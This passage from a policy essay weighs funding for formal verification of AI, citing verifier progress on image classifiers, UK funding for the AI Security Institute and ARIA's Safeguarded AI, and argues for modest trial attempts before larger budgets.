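The report's evidence on image classifiers comes from competitions up to 2023, and verifiers have improved since. It described VGG-16 as a challenge when all the pixels may change, but α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem in the 2025 competition. That progress doesn't overturn the judgement about language models. The National Academies still called for more research on scaling and for new approaches that go beyond it, such as training a generator to produce realistic changes in a scene and then verifying the network on every change the generator can produce.

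Britain is funding tests as well as guarantees. In October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The increase alone is twice the budget of Safeguarded AI.

Funders can also redirect money more easily than researchers. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that work on probability, programming languages and category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics that ARIA uses to combine different kinds of models. Few of these researchers would be as useful testing chatbots. But for the cybersecurity teams, ARIA wants people who understand security, formal methods and AI, and many of them could build monitors for AI agents instead. The opportunity cost is therefore highest for the cybersecurity work, which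 is also the part of the programme with the most certain benefits.

There is already a good case for expanding verification of conventional software that has a clear specification, provided the money goes to specifications, shared tools and adoption. A much larger budget for gatekeepers or for verifying frontier models is harder to justify until someone demonstrates a world model that is sound and useful in a difficult field. A few well-chosen attempts would cost far less than a full programme, and even a failed attempt could show which obstacle matters most.
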